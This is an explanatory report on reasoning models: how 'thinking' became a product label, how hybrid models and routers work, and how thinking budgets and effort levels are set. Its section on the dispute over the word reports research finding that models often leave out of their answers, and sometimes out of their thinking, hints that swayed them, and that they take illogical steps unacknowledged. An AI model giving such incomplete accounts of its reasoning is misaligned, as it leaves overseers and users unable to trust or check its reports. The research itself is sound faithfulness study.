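# Thinking modes and hybrid reasoning models: how "thinking" became a label, a setting and a default

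## What "thinking" means in a language model, and how the label spread

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on one. Since late 2024, the companies that build these models have used "thinking" for text that a model generates before its answer or between parts of it. They usually use "reasoning model" to mean a model that generates such text. The label was first used for separate models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3 made it a mode within a single model, and in later products it became a level that the user sets.

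### Tokens and working

Models read and write tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, and companies charge by the token. To produce one token, a model runs all the text so far through its network and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Each run takes about the same amount of computation, whether the next token is a comma or the last digit of a long sum, so writing more tokens means more computation per answer. A five-token answer takes five runs. If the model first writes 500 tokens of working, the total is 505 runs, and each run can use the text that earlier runs produced.

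A model that answers 47 × 36 directly has to get the first digits of "1692" right before the text contains any partial results. A model that writes out its working might generate "47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282, 1410 + 282 = 1692". Each step is easy, and the model can read both partial products when it adds them. Current models can solve a problem this small either way, but writing out the working makes a difference on problems with dozens of dependent steps.

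Researchers call this kind of working a chain of thought, and there are two ways to get a model to produce one. The older way is to ask for it, which doesn't change the model itself. A user can put a few worked examples into the request, or add "Let's think step by step", and an ordinary model will tend to imitate the worked solutions in its training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek objected in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that methods built on human examples are limited by what humans can do, since a model that copies people's solutions is unlikely to find better ones.

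The newer way is to train the model by reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's attempts, and the developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI did this first, with o1, but kept its method secret. DeepSeek published the method it used for its experimental model R1-Zero. It gave the model each question with an instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and the model produced 16 attempts per question. A program rewarded attempts for correct final answers, which it checked against a known result in mathematics or by running test cases on code. It gave a second reward of equal weight for using the tags properly. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

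Each attempt's score then became an "advantage", which compares it with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts, including the working, and lowers it for those in the wrong attempts. Two other terms in the formula keep each update small and keep the model close to an earlier copy of itself. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, their scores are the same and the question contributes no push in either direction.

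During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length, and *DeepSeek-R1* calls this growth an increase in "thinking time". R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the public model, R1, the company added thousands of examples of conversational working and a reward for keeping to one language. It accepted a slight loss of performance to make the working more readable.

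### How the label spread

OpenAI used both "thinking" and "reasoning" to describe o1 when it announced the model on 12 September 2024. Its research post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that o1 "thinks before it answers". The product announcement published the same day (OpenAI, 2024) called o1 a "reasoning model" and described a series designed "to spend more time thinking before they respond", "much like a person would". The research post reported a score of 74% on the AIME for o1, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time. The product announcement gave 83% and 13%, the figures for a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem. OpenAI kept the chain of thought hidden and showed users a model-written summary.

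Some of this vocabulary predated o1. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had for some months been using a special tag to make its models generate "thinking tokens" hidden from the user. OpenAI's o1 added large-scale training and a product that people chose for its thinking.

Alibaba's Qwen team followed within eleven weeks with QwQ-32B-Preview, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described on his blog on 27 November as "clearly inspired by" o1. Qwen's announcement called it a research model for advancing "AI reasoning capabilities", but the rest of the post was about thought. Qwen wrote that the model did better "when given time to ponder, to question, and to reflect", and closed by hoping to learn "how machines think and reason". The sample code on the model card (Qwen, 2024) still used the older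 method of asking for reasoning in the prompt, with the instruction "You should think step-by-step".

Qwen's post also included a long example of the model's working. The task was to add one pair of parentheses to 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 so that it equals 479. The model tried more than a dozen groupings, some of which broke the rule by using two pairs. It computed one wrong candidate three times and brought up subtraction, which the problem doesn't contain. Then it reached 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9, wrote "Wait a minute, that's exactly 479!", and checked the result. The example shows why people used the word "thinking", as well as the looping that Qwen listed among the model's faults.

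Google put "thinking" into a product name when it released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December 2024. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said the model was "trained to use thoughts to strengthen its reasoning", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024). Google's documentation, quoted that day in Willison's *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (2024), said the model was trained to generate the "thinking process" it goes through. 9to5Google (2024) reported that Google also used the phrases "explicitly shows its thoughts" and "trained to think out loud". Journalists tended to use OpenAI's term, "reasoning", instead. Albergotti (2024) put it in quotation marks in the headline *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*.

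DeepSeek used both "think" and "reason" in its product names. When it released R1 on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) invited the public to try "DeepThink" in its chat application, while programmers had to request a model called "deepseek-reasoner". By 25 February, the "think" tags had also become branding. Qwen (2025) published a post with an empty pair of the tags at the start of its title, and the post opened with a new model's reasoning about how to write its own announcement.

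Google's next launch, on 25 March 2025, applied the word "thinking" to a whole family of models. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, called the Gemini 2.5 models "thinking models, capable of reasoning through their thoughts before responding". He named Flash Thinking as the company's first such model and said Google was "building these thinking capabilities directly into all of our models". Once every model in a range has the same label, it no longer helps a buyer choose among them. Six months earlier, OpenAI had expected to keep releasing its GPT models alongside the o1 series.

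Technical documentation does not use "thinking" and "reasoning" consistently. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, explains that models use "reasoning tokens" to "think". Programmers cannot see these tokens, but they take up space in the model's context. Google's *Gemini 2.5* update distinguishes a model's "raw thoughts" from the tidied "thought summaries" that customers receive. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page and the documentation of the French company Mistral each use both "thinking" and "reasoning" for parts of a single feature.

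| Company | What it calls "reasoning" | What it calls "thinking" | Its name for the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | the type of model | what the model does with the tokens | reasoning tokens |
| Google | the ability | the type of model | thoughts, or raw thoughts |
| DeepSeek | the field that returns the text | the mode | chain-of-thought content |
| Qwen | the ability | what the model does when given time | thoughts |
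| Mistral | the setting for effort | the part of the response before the answer | thinking chunk |

The terms differ only in wording. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface, and its documentation page *Reasoning Tokens* treats "reasoning tokens" and "thinking tokens" as synonyms. This report uses "thinking tokens" for all of them.

### The dispute over the word

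Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University make the fullest case against the vocabulary in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They accept that generating these tokens improves answers, which they call "beyond dispute", but argue that no one should read the tokens as an account of how the model reached its answer. Phrases such as "hmm" and "aha" are common in the training text, so a model will reproduce them whether or not they mean anything. DeepSeek had presented an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's working as a sign of new problem-solving behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person who says "aha" is reporting a change of mental state, whereas the model's next run differs from the last only in having one more token as input.

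Their main experiments use mazes because a program can check the working. The group trained networks on maze problems, each with the correct path and the log of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. The trained networks then wrote A*-style logs before giving a path. Whether a log was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was right, especially on mazes unlike those in training. Next the group trained networks with each maze paired with the log from a different maze. Accuracy was high whether all the logs were correct or all were swapped, and it dipped only when the training set mixed the two.

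This is strong evidence that a model can benefit from working that makes no sense, but weaker evidence about the working in commercial products. The networks were trained specifically to solve mazes, and the group altered the logs during training. It did not test what happens when a model trained on correct logs has its working corrupted halfway through an answer. A second set of experiments is closer to ordinary use. The group fine-tuned general models from the Llama and Qwen families to answer questions, once with correct intermediate steps and once with incorrect ones, always ending in the right answer. The models trained on incorrect steps did better.

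Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating the length of the working as a measure of effort. A network trained on complex mazes often wrote enormous logs when given an open field with no walls, and in many cases it ran out of room. They also argue that DeepSeek's training method spreads the final reward evenly over an attempt's tokens, which in itself favours longer attempts. If so, the growth in "thinking time" would be partly a side effect of how the reward is calculated. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the "cost of thinking", measured in tokens for the models, is similar in reasoning models and humans. The journal published two replies in 2026, one from Hu and one from Vankov and colleagues, who objected that such a correlation cannot establish that models and people reason alike.

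Researchers have also tested whether the text leaves out something that drove the answer. They usually add a misleading hint to a question, keep the cases in which the hint swayed the model, and look for any mention of it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported such omissions, a result that Kambhampati and colleagues say the field "greeted with surprise". *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) has larger numbers, from 12 models with publicly available weights and 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of those cases, the thinking tokens mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Neither mentioned it in 11.8%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and both did in about 32%.

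Models mentioned the hint in their thinking tokens in roughly 88% of cases but in their answers in only about 33%, so the hidden text is a much better record. But in one case in nine they mentioned it in neither, and a reader can't tell which cases those are. Rates also varied widely by model and type of hint. For some combinations, the hint was mentioned in the thinking tokens alone in more than 90% of cases.

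Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when no hints have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined plainly illogical steps that models had taken without acknowledging them. In separate sessions, the researchers had each model grade its own earlier output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, identified an illogical step in all 13 questions where human checkers had confirmed one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in both of its cases. QwQ-32B-Preview missed its only case. The samples are tiny, but they are evidence against the explanation that the stronger models simply couldn't recognize the illogical steps.

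Defenders of the word can answer that the tokens help produce the answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily as the model was allowed more computation while answering. This is better evidence than the gap between o1 and GPT-4o, because those two models also differ in training. In the multiplication above, it is also hard to see how "1410" and "282" could help except by being the right partial products. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate instead that the tokens act as an addition to the user's request that makes a correct answer more probable, and that they need not mean anything to a human reader. Under either explanation, more tokens should help. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the content of a trained model's working on hard problems and see whether the answer changes.

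The philosophy paper *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) replies instead that imitating the step-by-step process people go through is itself a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. It compares this imitation to the quick, habitual judgments that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking. The argument does not directly address the Arizona group's complaint, which is about what users will infer from the text. Kambhampati and colleagues set aside whether models reason as humans do. In their experiment, participants who could not check a solution for themselves saw the answer alone, with the model's working, or with a summary of that working. Both the working and the summaries made them more likely to accept the answer, even when it was wrong. The result for summaries applies more widely, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold the raw tokens from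 their users.

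## Two ways to join fast and slow answers: one hybrid model or a router

Thinking before replying helps a chatbot get more hard questions right, but it wastes time and money on easy ones. Companies have found two ways to offer answers with and without thinking in one product. A hybrid reasoning model uses a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to answer either directly or after thinking. A router is a separate component that reads each request and sends it to one of several models, some of which think and some of which don't. The two can look the same to users, but with a router, a different model may answer from one message to the next.

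### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the case for one model

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and described it in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) as "both an ordinary LLM [large language model] and a reasoning model in one". Customers on paid plans could turn on "extended thinking", and programmers could also cap its length. Output tokens, including thinking tokens, cost $15 per million in both modes. At that rate, a direct answer of 500 tokens cost 0.75 cents, and the same answer after 5,000 tokens of thinking cost 8.25 cents.

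Anthropic argued that people use a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection, so reasoning should be part of a leading model and not a separate product. The analogy is weak evidence, since the best design for software need not resemble a brain. The company also argued that one model is more convenient to use. In a companion post, *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), it stressed that the setting gives "the very same model" more time rather than switching to another. Each doubling of the number of thinking tokens raised accuracy on mathematics questions by roughly the same number of points. Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to the thinking, and warned that users might find it more detached than Claude's normal replies.

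Anthropic also called the model "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market". Nous Research, a group that adapts openly available models, had announced one at least nine days earlier. Kowatek's *Nous Research launches toggle-on reasoning AI DeepHermes-3* (2025), dated 15 February, reported the release of DeepHermes-3 Preview that week. The OSAI Index's *DeepHermes* entry lists Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, as its base. Users turned on DeepHermes's reasoning through the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In the description on OpenRouter's *Nous* (2025) page, Nous more cautiously called DeepHermes "one of the first" models to unify the two modes. Anthropic's claim is true only if a preview of a small open model doesn't count as being "on the market".

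### How Qwen3 learned both modes

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) details how Alibaba's Qwen team trained its hybrid models. After learning to predict text, the family's largest mixture-of-experts model (235 billion parameters) and largest dense model (32 billion) went through four more stages of training.

In the first stage, Qwen introduced the network to long chains of thought. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with checkable answers, and removed any that an older model could solve without a chain of thought. Its earlier reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. Qwen threw out solutions that had wrong answers, were very repetitive or were obvious guesses, and trained the network to imitate a selection of the rest. It kept this stage short to leave room for improvement in the next one.

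The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, with the method DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1. At this point Qwen had a reasoning model like those of 2024, trained only to answer after thinking.

In the third stage, "thinking mode fusion", Qwen made the model a hybrid by training it on a mixture of examples with and without working. The second-stage model generated the thinking examples, which helped preserve what it had learned. The direct examples covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-play. Qwen marked the two kinds with the flags "/think" and "/no_think" in the user's message or the system prompt. It left the flag out of some thinking examples so that thinking became the default. In longer conversations, it inserted several flags at random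 and trained the model to follow the most recent one.

Each direct example also contained an empty thinking block, which is a tag that opens the thinking section followed immediately by the tag that closes it. This gives programmers a second way to turn thinking off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that they can set an option called "enable_thinking" to false. The software that formats the conversation then writes the empty block at the start of the model's reply. The model continues from this block, which was followed by an answer in its training examples. It uses the same weights whether thinking is on or off, and only the text it continues from differs.

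In the fourth stage, Qwen applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, including using tools and following the two flags. Qwen skipped most of this process for the smaller Qwen3 models and trained them to imitate the larger ones in both modes. This training took about a tenth of the computing time.

Qwen tested the 32-billion-parameter model after the second, third and fourth stages:

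| Test | Thinking, stage 2 | Thinking, stage 3 | Thinking, stage 4 | Direct, stage 3 | Direct, stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
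| ToolUse (calling other software) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

In thinking mode, the last two training stages lowered the model's scores by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in programming, but raised them by 12 points on following instructions and 22 on using tools. The mathematics loss is less than one problem on the 30-problem AIME set. Qwen guessed that training on a broad range of tasks had weakened the specialized skills, and it accepted the trade-off. The table cannot show whether joining the modes caused the loss, because the same stages also introduced the new general tasks. Qwen would have had to train a thinking-only model on those tasks to separate the two causes. The direct-answer scores also lack a comparison, because Qwen did not train a matching model that only answers directly.

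The table shows how much thinking adds when the weights are the same, which the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o does not. The finished model scored 81.4 on the AIME with thinking and 31.0 without it. On following instructions and using tools, the two modes scored within two points of each other.

Control over the modes was good but imperfect. The model scored 88.7 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth on Qwen's own test of whether it follows the flags in a long conversation. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared the smaller Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote out reasoning in the answer after the empty block, including words such as "wait" and "hmm". Qwen3-8B is one of the models that learned by imitation, so the larger ones may do this less. The paper recommended using more examples of direct answers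 in training and teaching the two modes in separate phases.

### Qwen splits the modes and joins them again

Less than three months after Qwen3's release in April 2025, the Qwen team began releasing separate models again. The Instruct models only answered directly, while the Thinking models always thought first. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model had no switch between modes. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split "a reversal from Qwen 3 in April". In its documentation, Qwen attributed the change to "input from the community and insights from further research". The newsletter Interconnects concluded that training a hybrid had been harder than the benefits justified.

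Junyang Lin, who led Qwen's technical work until March 2026, later explained in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the main difficulty was the training data. Customers want a direct model to be brief, fast and strict about format on repetitive jobs such as labelling and rewriting, but a thinking model has to explore alternatives and use more tokens on hard problems. If developers mix the two kinds of data carelessly, the result is "mediocre in both directions", with bloated thinking and direct answers that are less reliable and more expensive. Lin admitted that the team "did not get everything right". Many business customers also wanted cheap direct answers in bulk and had no use for a second mode.

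Lin's account comes from inside the project but doesn't include measurements of the damage. Alibaba also never gave up hybrids entirely, and the split applied mainly to the models whose weights it gave away. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* page from December 2025, the commercial Plus, Flash and Turbo models were all hybrids, with thinking off by default. They included a version of Flash dated 28 July 2025, the same month as the split.

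In 2026 the flagship models combined the modes again. Vercel's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* page lists "effective integration" of the modes as an improvement in the January version of Qwen3-Max. Qwen3.5 was a hybrid with thinking on by default, according to documentation from Qianwen AI, Alibaba's platform for programmers. Later documentation from Alibaba Cloud put most models since Qwen3 in the same category. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, also had thinking on by default. APIYI, a company that resells access to it, found that turning thinking off cut the output in an everyday chat test from about 158 tokens to 5. Alibaba made Qwen4-Max, the successor to Qwen3.8-Max, generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). It too was sold as a single flagship, without the separate Instruct and Thinking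 releases of 2025.

### GPT-5's router

OpenAI chose a router for GPT-5, which it launched on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 was a system of several models. A fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o and answered most questions, while a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3 and answered the harder ones. When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models answered instead. Programmers could call the thinking models directly, so the router mostly affected ChatGPT users.

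The router based its choice on four signals:

- the type of conversation
- how complex the request was
- whether the answer would need tools
- what the user explicitly asked for, for example by writing "think hard about this"

OpenAI trained its router continuously on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. A user who gets a poor quick answer and switches to the thinking model gives the router an example of a question it misjudged. Preferences are less reliable, since people may like a fast, friendly answer that is wrong.

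The router's choice affected accuracy and safety as well as speed. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking was right 55% of the time without web access and gpt-5-main 46%. In one test of attempts to trick the models into helping with non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output in 99.5% of cases and gpt-5-main in 93.4%. Any router has to predict which questions need thinking before either model starts work, which is difficult because even a short question can be hard.

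OpenAI wrote in the system card that it planned to combine the abilities in a single model "in the near future".

### The backlash and the rollback

The router replaced a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "very confusing mess". It malfunctioned on launch day, according to AI News' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many people had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and resented losing control over which model answered them. Some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, thought, but could not confirm, that the system might be sending parts of one request to different models and joining the results, which could explain contradictions within an answer.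 OpenAI said only that the router chose which model to use.

Users complained about more than routing. Many were upset that GPT-4o had disappeared, and William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were disappointed because GPT-5 didn't feel like a leap. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers and brought back a menu with the options Auto, Fast and Thinking. It also began to show which model had answered, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Partially Rolls Back GPT-5, Restores GPT-4o for Subscribers*.

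On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free and Go users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Altman had said soon after the launch that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to reply (summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*).

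OpenAI told WIRED that it made the change because free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and wrote in its release note that the aim was "to maximize choice". The second reason is weak, since the change removed an option and added none. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* pointed to the money saved. Slow replies and high costs could both have played a part, though the only evidence for lost users is a single anonymous source. Under 1% of free users had used reasoning before the router chose it for them, so a menu option was unlikely to keep the share near 7%.

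The router had also sent conversations with signs of mental distress to a reasoning model. This routing stopped for free and Go users too. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests.

### Cost and quality

A router can save money by sending easy questions to a smaller network, which makes every token cheaper to produce. A hybrid runs the same network in both modes, so it saves only by writing fewer tokens. That saving can still be large, as the drop from 158 tokens to 5 with Qwen3.8-Max shows. A hybrid is simpler to operate because the company doesn't have to run separate models for fast and slow answers. Qwen gave this as one of its reasons for fusing the modes. But Robert Nishihara of the software company Anyscale told Goldman that a company with a router can upgrade one model at a time.

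Training a hybrid can reduce quality because each mode can weaken the other, but developers can measure the damage before release, and Qwen's table suggests that it can be small. A router makes its mistakes on individual requests while people are using the product, and someone who gets a wrong answer from the fast model has no easy way of knowing that the slower one would have got it right. This favours the hybrid for a company that can manage the training. Separate models still make sense for customers who only ever need one kind of answer, such as those Lin described.

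### ChatGPT's thinking slider

By late October 2026, fourteen months after OpenAI announced its plan to merge its fast and slow models, most ChatGPT users were in effect using a single model for both kinds of answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* help page describes a "Thinking" slider for paying users with the levels Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. GPT-6 Sol handles every level except Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra. On the cheaper plans, free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna both for ordinary replies and when they select "Think" for a harder question.

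Business customers still have a form of automatic choice, a setting called "Higher intelligence" that lets ChatGPT add thinking on its own while the slider is at Instant. Even so, users know much more about what is answering them with the slider than they did with the router in August 2025, because they choose the level themselves and moving between the lower four levels does not change the model.

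Users can still end up with a different model from the one they chose. In 2026, Anthropic, which had argued for a single model, for safety reasons moved Claude Fable 5 users to a less capable model after some questions about biology. ChatGPT usually switches users because they have reached a usage limit. For example, it automatically moves customers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance to GPT-5.6 Thinking, an older model, at the lower Medium setting.

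## Budgets, effort levels and adaptive thinking: how the amount is set

ChatGPT's slider has named levels rather than amounts. Programmers who call a model from their own software have had three ways to control how much it thinks. A thinking budget is a number of tokens set as a limit or target. An effort level is a named setting, such as low or high, that guides how much the model thinks or works without fixing a number. With adaptive thinking, which Google calls dynamic thinking, the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. Callers often combine these controls, and can also set an output limit that caps thinking and answer together.

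| Control | What the caller fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking budget | a target number of thinking tokens | how many the model uses |
| Effort level | a relative amount of thinking or work | the number of tokens, and so the cost |
| Adaptive thinking | only that the model may think | whether it thinks, and for how long |
| Output limit | the maximum total of tokens | whether the model finishes its answer |

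### Thinking budgets

Anthropic offered a thinking budget with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A programmer could tell the model to think for no more than N tokens, for any N up to its output limit of 128,000. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the current guide to the setting, calls the budget "a target rather than a strict cap" and notes that Claude may stop well before reaching it. Anthropic therefore overstated the setting's precision when it wrote at launch that developers could "control precisely how long Claude spends on a problem". The smallest budget is 1,024 tokens. Anthropic suggests starting near that for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones.

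Google used budgets for its Gemini 2.5 models. Google's *Gemini thinking* gives a range of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0 to 24,576 for the cheaper Flash. Setting Flash to 0 turned thinking off, while −1 turned on dynamic thinking, the default for both models. Google warned that a model "might overflow or underflow the token budget". Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide for business customers, cautions that even with a budget of 0, "reasoning-style text" may still appear in the answer, as it did with Qwen3-8B.

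Budgets are probably imprecise because the model reads them much as it reads any other instruction. Anthropic's software writes the number into the prompt. The output limit is reliable because software stops the model when it gets there, whether or not it has finished. If a Gemini model reaches the limit while still thinking, the customer pays for the thinking and may receive an empty answer, according to Google Cloud's Portuguese guide *Pensando*. OpenAI describes the same risk and recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying its models.

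### Effort levels

OpenAI's o1 had three effort levels: low, medium and high. OpenAI now has seven: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max, although each model supports only some of them. OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode that does more work at whatever level the caller has chosen, and it charges for all of that work.

Google replaced budgets with "thinking levels" when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) described low and high levels, and Google's later documentation adds medium and minimal. At minimal, a model usually answers without thinking, but Google doesn't guarantee this. The Gemini 4 models have no minimal level. Carbon and Argon have low, medium and high, and Neon and Hydrogen also have xhigh.

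An effort level has no fixed meaning outside its model. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, so it has to translate one company's levels into another's. For the Gemini 3 family, it keeps low as low and changes every other level to high, so a programmer who asks the gateway for medium gets high.

The amount also changes between generations from the same company. Anthropic's *Effort* states that Claude Sonnet 5.5's levels are calibrated differently from Sonnet 5's, and that medium on Sonnet 5 is comparable to high on Sonnet 4.6. The default level can change too. It is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5, so a program that doesn't set effort drops from high to medium when it is upgraded from one to the other. Anthropic advises customers to test every level again on their own tasks instead of carrying over an old setting.

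Anthropic's effort setting also covers more than thinking. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the thinking setting determines whether Claude can think in a separate block before it answers, while effort determines how much work goes into the whole response, including the answer's text and any tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search engine). At low effort, Claude tends to combine several operations into one call, skip the explanation of its plan and confirm the result in a few words. Effort therefore matters even with thinking off. On Claude Fable 5.2, though, it barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic tells customers who want shorter replies to ask for them in the prompt.

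The chat applications have simpler versions of these controls. Claude's application has an effort menu with a recommended level marked "Default", according to Anthropic's help pages. The Gemini application has two levels, Standard and Extended. PhoneArena's *Gemini’s new thinking modes are now free for everyone* (2026) reported that Google opened both to free users in 2026.

### Adaptive thinking

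A fixed setting applies equally to every request, even when a user looks up a date and then asks for help finding a bug in the same conversation. With adaptive thinking, Claude may answer the first request directly and think at length about the second. The effort level changes how readily it thinks. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and thinks on most requests that would benefit from it at high effort. At max effort, the length of its thinking is not constrained.

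No effort level guarantees that Claude will think about a particular request. When Claude uses tools, it usually does most of its thinking right after the user's message, and it may process the tool results without thinking, even at max. It also tends to think less as a conversation gets longer. Anthropic has published another version of this guidance, apparently an older one, in which Claude "always thinks" at xhigh and max. Software that expects a thinking block in every reply could fail under the current rules.

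Users can also encourage Claude to think by adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message, or discourage it by adding "Answer directly without deliberating". The second phrase is unreliable on some newer models. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

Google's and OpenAI's models also adjust how much they think to suit the request. Google Cloud warns that a Gemini model may answer some requests without thinking even when the caller has set a level. OpenAI says its models reason "adaptively" at each effort level, using fewer tokens for simpler tasks. Unlike GPT-5's router, a model that is already thinking can continue if the problem turns out to be harder than it looked.

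### Why the companies gave up budgets

Anthropic's main reason for adaptive thinking is that the right amount of thinking varies. With a fixed budget, Claude thinks on every request, including trivial ones. Adaptive thinking suits customers whose requests range from easy to hard, and long tasks in which some steps need much more thought than others. The argument is a good one when software handles thousands of different requests, since nobody can choose a suitable budget for each one in advance.

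Google's stated reason is simplicity. Basu Mallick and Schmid called the levels "simplified parameters" and explained that Gemini 3 treats them as "relative guidelines" rather than "strict token guarantees". The token budgets that customers gave up were also approximate, since Google had already warned that its models could go over or under them.

Anthropic acknowledges that budgets remain useful to customers who need predictable response times or precise control over thinking costs, but those customers now have to use older models to set one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 accept budgets, though Anthropic has marked the feature for removal, and its generally available models from Opus 4.7 onwards return an error if a request sets one. Google still accepts budgets on Gemini 3 for compatibility. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* lists a newer Google model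 that has four levels and rejects budgets.

Anthropic has since reintroduced token budgets for a different purpose. A "task budget" gives Claude an advisory number of tokens for an entire job, including tool calls, and Claude decides how to divide them among the steps.

### What thinking costs

Companies charge the same rate for thinking tokens as for answer tokens. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a direct answer of 500 tokens cost $0.0075. With 10,000 thinking tokens added, the same answer cost $0.1575, or 21 times as much. A company handling 100,000 such requests a day would see its daily bill rise from $750 to $15,750.

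A model's price per token can therefore be a poor guide to its cost. *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) collects figures from SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions. Anthropic charges $40 for a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, well over twice the $15 that Google charges for Gemini 4 Neon. But Neon used an average of 2,385 output tokens per question and Fable 537, so a full run cost $7.99 with Neon and $5.15 with Fable. Their scores were almost equal, at 94.4% and 94.9%. In Copes's own earlier test, on a small programming task, Neon used almost eight times as many thinking tokens as Claude Opus 5.5 and cost three times as much.

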